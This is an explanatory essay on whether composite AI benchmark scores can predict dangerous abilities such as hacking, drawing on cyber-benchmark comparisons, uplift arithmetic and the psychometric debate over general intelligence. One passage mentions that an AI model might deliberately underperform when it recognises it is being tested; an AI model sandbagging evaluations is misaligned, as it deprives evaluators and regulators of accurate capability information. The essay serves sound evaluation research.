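# Can a general capability score predict dangerous abilities in unevenly skilled AI models?

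## What a composite score is and what it would have to predict

Companies that build artificial intelligence, and many of the people who buy or regulate it, compare AI models by a composite score, which combines results from many tests into one number. An AI model here means a trained system such as the ones behind chatbots and coding assistants. The score is convenient and works well for many purposes. But it may not help a developer or a government identify which models could do serious damage, because two models can have the same score while one is far better at breaking into computers.

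A pair of models from April 2026 comes close to that case. Meta's Muse Spark scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of ten benchmarks, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Life After Llama*. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* compared them on hacking-related tests. They scored nearly the same on WMDP-Cyber, a multiple-choice test of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, at 89.8% for Muse Spark and 90.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. But on Cybench, a set of 40 exercises that require exploiting a weakness in a target to retrieve a hidden piece of text, Muse Spark solved 65.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 93.0%. On CyberGym, which asks for code that makes a program crash through a known flaw, Muse Spark scored 43.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%.

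The comparison is rough. Meta took Claude's hacking figures from Anthropic, which ran only 37 of the 40 Cybench exercises. Even if Claude had failed the other three, it would still have scored 86%. The composite index also seems to have changed since April, because a later listing in OODA Loop's *Muse Spark 1.2* gives the April version of Muse Spark 43 rather than 52. So the near-tie applies only to the index as it stood in April 2026, with the ten benchmarks then in use.

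### From many tests to one number

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. A correlation measures how closely scores on two benchmarks go together, on a scale from −1 to 1. It is 1 when the scores rise together along a straight line, 0 when they have no straight-line relationship, and negative when models that do well on one benchmark tend to do badly on the other. A rank correlation uses only the order of the models on each benchmark and ignores the gaps between their scores.

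In people, nearly all correlations between tests of mental ability are positive. Someone with a large vocabulary is likely to be better than average at spatial puzzles and at remembering a string of digits. Psychologists call this pattern a positive manifold. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between human ability tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. AI models show the same pattern more strongly. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found that every pair among twelve benchmarks in a July 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard correlated positively, with a mean rank correlation of 0.79.

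When every test correlates with every other, a method called factor analysis can often summarise much of the pattern with a single dimension, on which each test-taker has one position. That dimension is the general factor. It is a summary of correlations, and finding one does not prove that a single mechanism inside the brain or the AI model produces them. A test's loading is the strength with which it reflects the factor. In the simplest statistical model there is only one factor, and each result splits into two parts:

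**test score = loading × general factor + residual**

The equation is easiest to read in standardised units, where the average is 0 and one unit is one standard deviation, the usual measure of how far scores spread around their average. If the scores follow a normal distribution (the bell-shaped curve), about 16% of test-takers score more than one standard deviation above the average. In these units, the loading is also the correlation between the test and the general factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) gives the version for many tests and possibly several factors as x = Lf + e, where x lists the scores, L the loadings, f the positions on the factors and e whatever remains.

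If a hacking test has a loading of 0.9 and an AI model stands at 1.0 on the general factor, the equation predicts a hacking score of 0.9. If the model scores 2.0, its residual is 1.1. The residual can contain real hacking skill that the general factor does not capture, or error, such as a confusing question or a lucky run, and we can't tell these apart from a single result. A spike is a large positive residual that comes from real skill. An AI model with several large residuals in either direction has an uneven profile.

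*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a factor analysis of 156 language models on ten widely used benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the total variance (a measure of how much scores differ), and every loading was above 0.76. Results like these are the main argument for composites, because if AI models differ mostly along one dimension, one number can report most of what there is to know about them.

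The simplest composite is the mean of all the results. Epoch AI, a research group, uses a more elaborate method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which places about 40 benchmarks of different difficulty on one scale. With either method, the residuals of separate tests partly cancel, which makes a composite steadier than any one benchmark but also hides spikes. If an AI model does two standard deviations better than predicted on one of ten equally weighted tests, the mean rises by only 0.2 standard deviations. A reader who sees only the mean cannot tell that rise from a slight improvement on every test.

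*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the technical paper behind the ECI, acknowledges that its statistical model assumes one number per AI model, while in practice an AI model may be ahead in coding and behind in handling images. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* likens the ECI to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in ability as the step from 85 to 100. The size of the steps depends on assumptions in the statistical model, so a five-point gap may not represent the same difference in ability at the top of a scale as at the bottom.

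### How a strong correlation can miss a spike

Even if general scores and hacking scores have a correlation of 0.9, one does not predict the other with near-certainty. Suppose both scores are standardised and normally distributed, and hacking ability becomes dangerous at one standard deviation above the mean. An AI model with an exactly average general score has a predicted hacking score of 0, so it will cross the threshold only if its actual hacking score exceeds the prediction by more than 1.

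If the correlation is r, the standard deviation of the residuals is √(1 − r²) times that of the original scores. At r = 0.9, the general score accounts for 81% of the variance, but the residuals still have 44% of the original standard deviation. The standard deviation is the relevant measure because a danger threshold is set on the scale of scores, not squared scores. A threshold one original standard deviation above the prediction is 1/0.44, or about 2.3, residual standard deviations away. If the residuals are normally distributed, the chance of exceeding it is about 1%. At r = 0.7, the residuals have 71% of the original standard deviation, so the same threshold is only 1.4 residual standard deviations away and the chance is about 8%.

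A 1% chance of crossing the threshold may be tolerable for one AI model, but developers release many. If 50 models with average general scores were independent, the chance that at least one crosses would be about 42% at a correlation of 0.9 and about 99% at 0.7. Real models are not independent, because they share training data and methods, and some are derived directly from others. If they tend to cross together, the chance that at least one crosses is lower, but the expected number of crossings is still about 0.5 at a correlation of 0.9 and about four at 0.7.

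A regulator might use the composite as a filter, running hacking tests only on AI models whose composite was itself at least one standard deviation above the mean. Under the same assumptions, this filter would leave untested about 27% of all the AI models above the danger threshold if the correlation were 0.9, and about 47% if it were 0.7. Most of these untested models would have composites above average but below the cut-off, so a lower cut-off would catch many of them, but it would also require more testing.

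Correlations of 0.9 and 0.7 are close to published figures for ordinary benchmarks. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.90 between single benchmarks and the ECI, with a range from 0.46 to 0.96, and a median of 0.73 between one benchmark and another. With a correlation of 0.46, an average AI model would have a 13% chance of crossing. The 0.90 is somewhat inflated because each benchmark is part of the ECI and so is partly correlated with itself. Zhu avoided this by leaving a benchmark out and predicting it from the mean of the others. For four benchmarks of paid professional work and agent-like tasks, the mean accounted for 77% of the variance, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.88. Those benchmarks cover office work and software tools, however, and a hacking or biology test could correlate quite differently with the composite.

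The correlation also depends on which AI models are compared. As Epoch AI explains, models released years apart will rank in much the same order on almost any benchmark, which raises correlations. Correlations are lower among this year's leading models because their general ability varies less, an effect statisticians call range restriction. If the spread in general ability shrinks by half while the residuals stay the same, a correlation of 0.9 falls to about 0.72. The models are no more uneven than before, but one standard deviation of general ability among close rivals is a smaller difference than one standard deviation across six years of progress. The lower correlation therefore doesn't make a model with a given general score any more likely to cross a danger threshold fixed in absolute terms.

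The calculation makes two further assumptions, one that may overstate the risk and one that may understate it. The first is that the whole residual is real skill. If a tenth of the variance in the hacking test were pure error, and the composite contained none, the observed correlation of 0.9 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.95. An average AI model would then have less than a 0.1% chance of truly being above the threshold, and the chance that at least one of 50 such models was above it would be about 4%, not 42%. The second assumption is that residuals follow a bell curve, which makes large ones rare, as they would be if spikes came from many small accidents. But a developer who trains an AI model intensively on one field produces a large residual on purpose, and a normal curve is no guide to how often companies will choose to do that.

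### The average, the weakest skill and the strongest skill

If a composite score misses one unusually strong skill, whether that matters depends on how skills combine to cause harm. In some cases, the harm depends on the model's average ability. For example, a fraud ring that uses an AI model for hundreds of unrelated tasks, from translating letters to fixing spreadsheets, gains roughly in proportion to the model's overall ability, and no single task determines whether the scheme succeeds. A composite score works well for that kind of danger, provided its tests resemble those tasks.

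When a task requires several steps and every one is necessary, a model's weakest skill determines whether it can complete the task. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) points out that a cyberattacker has to find a weakness in the software and then develop an exploit, a working method of taking advantage of it. Even great skill at one is useless without some ability at the other. Muse Spark's hacking tests illustrate this. Irregular's *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* tested the AI model on both separate attack techniques and complete multi-stage scenarios. It solved four of the six hardest separate tasks at least once. In the scenarios, it surveyed the target competently and sometimes gained a first foothold, but it finished none of them because it could not reliably join the steps together. Its successor did only slightly better,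 completing one scenario in Irregular's *Assessing Muse Spark 1.1 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

A model's danger depends on its strongest skill when one ability is enough to cause harm, most often because somebody else supplies the rest. Irregular judged that Muse Spark, despite its failures in the full scenarios, might still give targeted help to a skilled operator, for instance by automating one step of an attack. The model's inability to plan a whole campaign would matter little to that operator.

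A worked example shows how far these rules can disagree about the same AI models. A task has three steps, and all three must succeed. AI model A succeeds at each step with probability 0.6. AI model B succeeds with probability 0.9 at the first step, 0.5 at the second and 0.4 at the third. Both average 0.6, so a composite built from the three steps would rate them equal. A person who wants to carry out the task succeeds at each step with probability 0.8, and uses an AI model only for steps where it does better than that. If success at one step does not affect success at the next, the probabilities multiply:

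| Who attempts the task | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | All three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.216 |
| B alone | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.180 |
| The person alone | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.512 |
| The person with A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.512 |
| The person with B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.576 |

When the AI models work alone, A is more dangerous than B. For any given average, an even profile yields the highest product, so unevenness always lowers the chance of success for an AI model that has to do everything itself. When the person is in charge, B is more dangerous. A is worse than the person at every step and adds nothing, but B has one skill better than the person's, which raises the chance of success from 0.512 to 0.576. Evaluators call such a gain uplift, meaning how much an AI model improves a person's success at a task over what they could do without it.

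The size of the uplift depends on the person as much as on the AI model. Someone who has a 0.9 probability of success at each of the second and third steps, but only 0.2 at the first, finishes alone with probability 0.162. A raises that to 0.486 and B to 0.729. Even A, the mediocre AI model, triples the chance of success, because it is much better than the person at the first step. The arithmetic also assumes that the person knows which steps the AI model does better. Someone who handed the whole job to B would succeed with probability 0.18, which is much worse than the all-round person in the table would do alone.

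A composite score therefore predictably overrates an uneven AI model that must complete a whole chain of steps by itself, and underrates the same model when its user needs only its best skill. A better average of the same tests would not fix either error, because both come from averaging.

### From composite to test, from test to ability, from ability to harm

Saying that a composite score predicts danger involves three claims. The first is that the composite predicts an AI model's score on a hazard test, a test of knowledge or skill that could help someone cause severe harm. The second is that the hazard-test score predicts what the model can really do. The third is that this ability leads to harm. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as if it proved the others.

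Correlations between composites and benchmarks can show only whether a composite predicts a hazard-test score, and the answer varies with the test. Muse Spark and Claude Opus 4.6 had nearly the same composite score, which would seem an excellent guide if checked against WMDP-Cyber but a poor one if checked against Cybench. The agreement on WMDP-Cyber deserves some suspicion. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90.1% and 90.5% on it, so four models from four companies finished within a point of one another. They may be equally knowledgeable, or the test may have reached its ceiling, which can happen well below 100% when some questions are faulty, as Epoch AI notes of benchmarks in general. If so, the test can no longer show whether any model is unusually strong in this area.

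**Whether a hazard-test score predicts real ability** is a question about measurement. Social scientists use the word "construct" for a quantity that nobody can measure directly, such as openness to experience, and Kearns argues that an AI model's abilities are constructs too. A mathematics benchmark, for example, is only an indicator of what people care about, which is whether the model can do mathematics.

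Indicators can understate ability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a test can establish a lower bound on what an AI model can do, but never an upper bound. In their example, a benchmark for exploiting a common type of memory error in software, GPT-4 Turbo at first succeeded in 5% of cases. After other researchers built better supporting software around the same model, it succeeded in 71% of cases with one attempt each and in 100% with several. Refusals can also hide ability. Meta gave no chemistry and biology scores for Claude Opus 4.6 because the model declined so many of the questions. An AI model might also underperform on purpose if it recognised that it was being tested.

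Scores can also be too high, which somewhat weakens the case for treating them as a guaranteed minimum. Kearns describes contamination, in which benchmark questions end up in the training data and an AI model reproduces memorised answers. Meta saw signs of this on MLE-bench, a benchmark of machine-learning competitions, where Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro seemed to recall the winning solutions in some runs. Such a success shows that the AI model can solve that problem, but it is weak evidence that the model can solve others. Tests also differ from real conditions. Axios, in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), reported that several companies were building new hacking benchmarks because fixed tests no longer captured how leading AI models behave in realistic settings.

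These faults can make the composite look either less or more predictive of danger than it is. Random error in a hazard test makes the test's correlation with the composite weaker than the composite's correlation with the real ability. But if the hazard test and many of the composite's benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, part of their correlation may reflect the AI models' skill at answering such questions. The composite's correlation with real hacking or laboratory work would then be lower than the published one, and testing more models would not reveal the difference.

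Whether an AI model's ability leads to harm depends on many things outside the model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide by Carter Musheno for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the problem using a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The rungs of the ladder are the actor's expertise, money, materials, access and staff. Each actor already has some rungs, and an AI model can add others. On this account, an ability is dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". An AI model that explains uranium enrichment perfectly still doesn't supply centrifuges, so the explanation is of little use to a lone amateur but possibly very useful to a state that already has a civilian nuclear industry. The same arithmetic applies as in the three-step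 task, where the person's own probabilities represent the rungs already in place.

CSIS cites two findings from biology that show how much success on a hazard test can differ from success in practice. In one study, people without expert training who used a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A trial in a real laboratory, with 153 participants and AI models from mid-2025, found that using the models had no significant effect on whether people completed a multi-stage procedure. Writing the protocol is one step, and the laboratory trial also tested manual skill, patience and the ability to notice when something had gone wrong.

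## The dispute over general intelligence in human testing

Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether the general factor in human tests, called g, is a real ability that makes people do well on many tests, or only a summary of correlations that have other causes. The answer matters for any composite score, because a score that only summarizes correlations can stop predicting performance when their causes change.

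### From one factor to a hierarchy

The argument began with the British psychologist Charles Spearman. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), he compared boys' ranks in four school subjects with their musical talent and their ability to tell two nearly identical tones apart. Every correlation was positive, from 0.83 between classics and French down to 0.40 between music and pitch discrimination.

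The correlations also followed a regular order. French correlated with each of the other four measures a little less than classics did, at 86% to 98% of the strength. One common factor would produce roughly this pattern. If two tests have nothing in common except a general factor, their correlation is the product of their loadings:

**correlation of tests 1 and 2 = loading of test 1 × loading of test 2**

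French's correlations should then be a fixed fraction of those for classics, apart from chance variation. That variation was considerable because the music and pitch results came from only 22 boys. Spearman concluded that the correlations came from "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". He allowed for exceptions, and remarked that the school's best musician was far from the top intellectually.

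Spearman's own data already showed that one factor could not fully explain the correlations between tests. Two Latin exercises had something in common that two French exercises lacked, and vice versa. Larger sets of tests revealed many such group factors, which affect some tests but not others. In 1938 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed seven separate abilities, including verbal comprehension, spatial visualisation, memory and reasoning. He could do so because different sets of factors can fit the same correlations equally well, and the analyst has to choose among them. Spearman and Hans Eysenck replied in 1939 that Thurstone's seven abilities were correlated with one another. Thurstone later accepted that there might be a higher-level general factor, according to *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, a 2013 blog post by the pseudonymous writer Dalliard.

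John Carroll combined the two views in 1993, after reanalysing more than 460 sets of test data. In his hierarchy, narrow abilities are at the bottom, broad ones such as reasoning and acquired knowledge are in the middle, and g is at the top. When he applied this approach to a battery of 29 tests, g accounted for 59% of the variance that the tests shared, and nine broad abilities accounted for the rest.

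g's share of the total variance is a different figure, because each test also has variance of its own. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gives 40% to 60% as the usual range for the first component in human test batteries, compared with the 75% reported for language models on ten benchmarks. The first component is the weighted sum of the tests that accounts for the most variance. If k tests all correlate at r, its share is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k, so ten tests that correlate at 0.45 give about 50%. Some estimates are lower, partly because they use a factor, which excludes each test's own variance, while a component includes some of it. So g leaves roughly half of the variance in human test scores unexplained.

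### How a general factor can appear without a general ability

Godfrey Thomson, another British psychologist, showed in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (1916) that Spearman's pattern could arise with no general factor at all. He imitated mental tests with dice. Each die represents some small element of the mind, and a test score is the sum of the dice that the test uses. Two tests correlate when they use some of the same dice:

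**correlation = shared dice / √(dice in test 1 × dice in test 2)**

A small version needs only ten dice, labelled A to J, and four tests:

| Test | Dice added together |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary | A, B, C, G |
| Arithmetic | A, D, E, H |
| Puzzles | B, D, F, I |
| Memory | C, E, F, J |

Each imaginary person's scores come from one throw of all ten dice, added up as the table shows. Each test uses four dice and every pair of tests shares exactly one, so every correlation is 1/√(4 × 4), or 0.25. No die affects more than two tests, yet a single general factor fits these correlations perfectly, with a loading of 0.5 on every test, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25. The first component accounts for 44% of the variance, which is within the usual human range.

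Thomson used 145 dice to simulate ten tests, counting no die in more than five of them. He and his students threw the dice for 36 imaginary boys and applied Spearman's check, which should give about 1 when a general factor is present. The result was 1.04. Thomson concluded that Spearman's calculations could not distinguish general ability from overlapping elements, but he did not conclude that general ability was a fiction.

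Thomson had arranged those overlaps deliberately, but in later versions he let chance decide which elements a test used. In *A Gaggle of g's*, Tredoux (2025) calculates that if two tests draw fractions p₁ and p₂ of one large pool of elements, their expected correlation is √(p₁p₂). A general factor with loadings √p₁ and √p₂ gives the same correlation. Tredoux, who defends Spearman, thinks this counts against Thomson, because an element that can help on any test is already a small piece of general ability.

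Another objection to Thomson's account is that remembering digits forwards and backwards should use many of the same elements, but scores on the two correlate only modestly. Brain damage can also destroy one ability and spare others that usually go with it, which is hard to explain if those abilities depend on the same elements. Even so, the account has had a modern revival. *Measuring mental capacity* (Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary, 2013) found it statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's, although the two imply very different things about how the brain works.

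Abilities could also become correlated by helping one another to grow. A better memory makes it easier to learn good strategies, for example, and good strategies make memory more efficient. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, call this mutualism and borrow an equation from ecology to describe it:

**dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ**

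Here xᵢ is a person's level of ability i, and dxᵢ/dt is its growth rate. The growth parameter aᵢ scales that rate, Kᵢ is the limit the ability would reach on its own, and Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j boosts ability i. The first term describes growth that slows as the ability nears its limit. The second adds up the boosts from all the other abilities. Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, so each ability ends at its own limit plus the total boost from the others.

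Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each and drew the limit on each ability independently. When the abilities did not help one another, the correlations between them were near zero. When each ability helped every other with a strength (M) of 0.05, the correlations were close to 0.5 and a single factor fitted the results. When the help was stronger within four groups of abilities than between them, the result was a hierarchy like Carroll's. In these simulations, two people can have the same high overall score, one because of exceptionally high limits in memory and the other because of exceptionally high limits in language.

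Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's *Process Overlap Theory* (2016) is closer to Thomson's account, but it distinguishes a few processes needed for many kinds of test, such as controlling attention and holding information in mind while using it, from others needed only for verbal or only for spatial problems. A strength in one kind of process cannot make up for a weakness in another. Suppose a person has a 50% chance of managing the attention that a spatial puzzle requires and a 90% chance of managing the spatial part. If the chances are independent, the person solves the puzzle 45% of the time, and perfect spatial skill would raise that only to 50%. Weak attention would also lower this person's scores on verbal tests. Scores on different tests therefore correlate, even though each test depends on several distinct processes, none of which is general intelligence.

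### The case for g

Defenders of g point out that it appears even where test designers tried to avoid it. Dalliard cites the Cognitive Assessment System, a battery built on a theory that rejects g and divides intelligence into four processes. A later analysis found that its general factor was statistically indistinguishable from that of a conventional battery. In a study of twins and their families, participants took 42 tests from three separately designed batteries, and all 861 correlations between pairs of tests were positive. The general factors from the three batteries were almost identical, with correlations above 0.95.

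Dalliard takes this near-identity as evidence against Thomson, arguing that batteries which draw on different elements should yield different general factors. That would follow if each battery drew on its own part of the mind. But if all the tests draw at random from one large pool, the formula √(p₁p₂) applies equally to tests in the same battery and tests in different ones, so the general factors should still be nearly identical. The finding is strong evidence that g does not depend on the choice of tests, but it doesn't show what g is.

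General scores also predict performance outside intelligence tests, such as at school. In a large British study that Dalliard cites, g at age 11 explained about 59% of the variance in mathematics exam results five years later, 40% to 50% in English and foreign languages, and 18% in art and design. Verbal ability added only about 2% on average beyond what g explained. Roth and colleagues' meta-analysis *Intelligence and School Grades* (2015) found a correlation of 0.54 between intelligence and school grades more broadly, after correcting for measurement error and range restriction.

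The figures for jobs are lower, and researchers dispute how much to correct them. Employers tend to hire high scorers, and this narrower range of scores, called range restriction, weakens the correlation among the employees researchers can study. Schmidt and Hunter corrected for this in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (1998) and estimated a correlation of 0.51 between general mental ability and job performance. Sackett and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022) that the correction was far too large for studies of people already in their jobs, and reduced the estimate to 0.31. Their further analysis, limited to studies from this century, gave 0.22. Oh, Le and Roth replied in the *Journal of Applied Psychology* in 2023 that range restriction among existing employees can be substantial, and that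 omitting the correction makes the estimate too low.

The difference is large in practice, since a correlation of 0.51 accounts for 26% of the variance in job performance and one of 0.22 for only 5%. Researchers also dispute whether narrower abilities improve the forecast. US Air Force studies found that tests tailored to each speciality added little to the forecast from g, whereas *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004) holds that specific abilities refine long-term forecasts. Dalliard accepts that specific abilities can matter among people with high general scores, whose abilities tend to be less uniform.

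### Gould's and Shalizi's criticisms

The biologist Stephen Jay Gould made the best-known attack on g in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). He accused Spearman and his followers of reification, or treating an abstraction as a physical thing. He argued that positive correlations need not have a common cause, since his own age, the population of Mexico and the price of Swiss cheese had all risen together. He also cited Thurstone's work as proof that g disappears when the factors are chosen differently.

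The argument from Thurstone is the weaker of the two, because his separate abilities turned out to be correlated, and g reappeared when those correlations were factor-analyzed. The charge of reification is valid against anyone who infers a thing in the brain from correlations alone. Tredoux answers that Thomson's account is no better, because it reifies many small elements instead of one large one. But Thomson's argument against Spearman required only that such elements could exist. By 1950 Thomson would accept factors if psychologists treated them as statistical coefficients, perhaps no more "real" than an index of the cost of living, and he allowed that g might still be useful and influential in people's lives.

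The statistician Cosma Shalizi pointed out in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007) that when all the correlations in a set of tests are positive, factor analysis is mathematically guaranteed to yield a general factor on which every test has a positive loading. Finding one therefore adds nothing to the discovery that the tests correlate. The factor need not account for much of the variance, but it often does. When Shalizi generated random sets of positive correlations among five imaginary tests, a single factor accounted for 47% of the variance on average. He then simulated Thomson's account with 11 tests and 2,766 independent abilities. In the first run, one factor accounted for 48% of the variance, and a standard check indicated that no other factors were needed. The average over a thousand runs was lower, at 29%.

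Shalizi also claimed that intelligence tests correlate because psychologists design them to. Dalliard's examples are a good answer, since several designers wanted to measure separate abilities and still got correlated scores. But the examples do not rebut Shalizi's simulations, which take the positive correlations as given and show that many different causes could produce them. Shalizi admits that his simulation is flawed because real intelligence tests fail the one-factor check that his invented scores passed.

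Dalliard's main reply is that g would be real and important even if it had many small causes. A person's height is the sum of the lengths of many bones, but people still differ in height, and height can help predict other things. Shalizi accepts that an IQ score could predict college grades or salaries without measuring a single underlying ability. So they are partly arguing about different questions, one about whether g is useful for prediction and the other about whether it is a cause.

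### When a summary stops predicting

As long as circumstances stay the same, a score that only summarizes test results can predict as well as one that measures an underlying cause. In the small dice example, the total of the vocabulary, arithmetic and puzzle scores correlates at 0.35 with the memory score. A real general ability with a loading of 0.5 on every test would produce the same correlation, so someone who only wanted to predict memory scores would not need to know which account was true.

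The dispute matters once training changes some of the abilities. Suppose coaching adds two points to die A. Vocabulary and arithmetic each rise by two points, so the three-test total rises by four. A forecasting rule based on the uncoached scores would predict that memory rises by two-thirds of a point, but memory does not rise because it does not use die A. If a general ability caused all four scores and the coaching had improved that ability, memory would have risen too. Mutualism predicts a result between these two, in which the other abilities rise but by less than the trained one. In the simulation with 16 abilities, permanently raising one ability's limit by 1 would eventually raise that ability by 1.14 and each of the others by 0.19.

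A general cause is therefore a reason to expect gains from training to spread, but only if the training acts on that cause and not on skills specific to the tests. Evidence from people suggests that training usually acts on specific skills. In a meta-analysis that Dalliard cites, people who retook intelligence tests improved most on the tests with the lowest g loadings. Another found that working-memory training improved the skills people practised but not other abilities. Dalliard concludes that g is a central capacity that training rarely changes. The results would also fit Thomson's account if practice affected only elements that few tests share. They are harder to reconcile with mutualism, in which lasting gains should spread. Even under mutualism, though, a temporary boost that left the limits unchanged would fade. On any of the three accounts, training aimed at some of the tests in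 a composite can raise the score without equally improving the abilities it is supposed to predict.

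## People whose test profiles are uneven

Many people have uneven profiles without any coaching, and psychologists disagree about how much an overall score means for them. They mostly argue about the Wechsler scales, widely used IQ tests with separate versions for children (the WISC) and adults (the WAIS). The third edition of the WISC, from 1991, gives a full-scale IQ and four part-scores called indexes: verbal comprehension, perceptual organization (mostly picture and block puzzles), freedom from distractibility (mental arithmetic and repeating digits) and processing speed. All five scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Psychologists call large differences between a person's indexes scatter. Slaughter explains in *Structural and Incremental Validity of the Full-Scale IQ* that experts and graduate programmes have long taught that scatter makes the full-scale score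 unsound for diagnosis.

### Whether scatter invalidates a full-scale IQ

Fiorello, Hale and colleagues (2002), in *IQ interpretation for children with flat and variable test profiles*, defended that teaching with data from 873 children in the sample used to set the test's norms. They called a profile variable if at least two indexes differed by a statistically significant amount. By that standard, 707 children (81%) had variable profiles and 166 had flat ones. The average full-scale IQ was 100 in both groups.

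They then used commonality analysis, which divides the variance in full-scale IQ into parts that only one index can account for and parts that two or more indexes account for equally well. In the flat group, 89% of the variance was shared between indexes. In the variable group, only 36% was shared, and 2% was common to all four. Fiorello and colleagues concluded that for about four-fifths of typical children, full-scale IQ may not adequately represent general intelligence. *Interpreting Intelligence Test Results for Children with Disabilities* (Fiorello, Hale and colleagues, 2007) reached a similar conclusion about 128 children with learning disabilities, 71 with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder and 29 with brain injuries.

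Watkins, Glutting and Lei (2007) tested whether a point of full-scale IQ predicts less about school results for children with significant scatter. They matched these children to children without significant scatter who had the same full-scale IQ, age, sex and ethnicity. It did not predict less in any of the three samples, which had 412, 460 and 136 children. Full-scale IQ predicted reading and mathematics scores, and taking account of scatter did not significantly improve the prediction. The 460 children were all in special education, so the finding is not limited to typical children. However, the smallest sample had only 68 children in each group and could easily have missed a modest effect.

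Part of the contrast that Fiorello and colleagues found in 2002 comes from the way they formed their groups. Choosing children whose indexes are close together makes the indexes correlate strongly within that group, and choosing children whose indexes are far apart does the opposite. For two scores with equal variance:

**correlation = (variance of their sum − variance of their difference) / (variance of their sum + variance of their difference)**

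Suppose two indexes are normally distributed and correlate at 0.6 in the whole population, and a profile counts as flat if the two scores are within 12 IQ points of each other. The correlation rises to 0.89 among children with flat profiles and falls to 0.27 among the rest, even though all the scores come from the same distribution. Fiorello and colleagues also left out children with IQs below 80 or above 120, which reduced the standard deviation of IQ from 15 to about 10. With that restriction, the correlations in the example become 0.78 for the flat group and −0.09 for the uneven group. Sorting children this way would therefore produce a large difference in shared variance even if all the children's abilities were organised in the same way.

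This objection is weaker against the results for children with diagnoses, because the researchers did not select them for scatter. But even if a child's IQ is a sum of quite separate abilities, that sum may still predict how well the child reads.

The two sides also disagree about which scores to enter first in a statistical forecast. Defenders of full-scale IQ enter it first and find that the indexes add little. Fiorello and colleagues object that the total and the indexes consist largely of the same subtests, so whichever is entered first is credited with most of what they both predict. When members of their group entered the indexes first, full-scale IQ added little. That result was almost guaranteed, because a total can hardly add anything to the parts that make it up. The defenders' result is more informative, because a forecast that gave each index its own weight could have been much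 better than one based on the total.

The WISC result holds for other tests. In *Invalidating the Full Scale IQ Score*, McGill (2016) found that the five part-scores of the Kaufman Assessment Battery for Children added only trivially to the overall score's prediction of school achievement. Overall scores also seem to remain predictive for high-scoring children with uneven profiles. In *Predictive Ability of the General Ability Index (GAI)*, Rowe, Kingsley and Thompson (2010) studied 88 children whom schools were testing for gifted programmes. All had significant scatter in their scores, and full-scale IQ still predicted their achievement in reading and mathematics.

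All these studies used broad school subjects as the outcome. In *Is the Demise of IQ Interpretation Justified?* (2007), Hale, Fiorello and colleagues replied to their critics that separate scores are useful in clinical work with children who have disabilities. A psychologist may want to know why a particular child cannot read, and a good forecast of the child's reading score does not explain that.

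### How much of a gap is real

Anyone who wants to use the separate scores has to establish that the gaps between them are real. Psychologists measure this by reliability, the proportion of the variance in a score that does not come from measurement error. Caruso, Witkiewitz and colleagues (2001), in *The Frequency of Reliable Component Difference Scores for the Wechsler Intelligence Scale*, give the formula for the difference between two scores with equal means and standard deviations:

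**reliability of difference = (r₁₁ + r₂₂ − 2r₁₂) / (2 − 2r₁₂)**

Here r₁₁ and r₂₂ are the reliabilities of the two scores and r₁₂ is the correlation between them. Subtracting one score from the other removes much of what they have in common but leaves the errors of both. The verbal and perceptual indexes of the WISC's third edition correlate at 0.63. If each has a reliability of 0.92, the difference has a reliability of 0.78. If they correlated at 0.85 and were each just as reliable, the difference would have a reliability of only 0.47. One person's departure from the general factor is therefore harder to measure when the tests reflect that factor more strongly.

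*Difference score reliabilities within the RIAS-2 and WISC-V* reports reliabilities from 0.36 to 0.87 for differences between composite scores on the fifth edition of the WISC. At a reliability of 0.36, nearly two-thirds of the variation in the differences is measurement error.

A statistically significant gap between two scores can also be common. In an example from Caruso and colleagues, a child scores 100 on a verbal measure and 80 on a perceptual one. This gap is significant, but 35.5% of the children in the norm sample had one at least as large. That figure comes from a scoring method that makes the scores uncorrelated, which produces bigger gaps. With ordinary indexes, about 12% of children would have a gap of at least 20 points if differences followed a normal curve.

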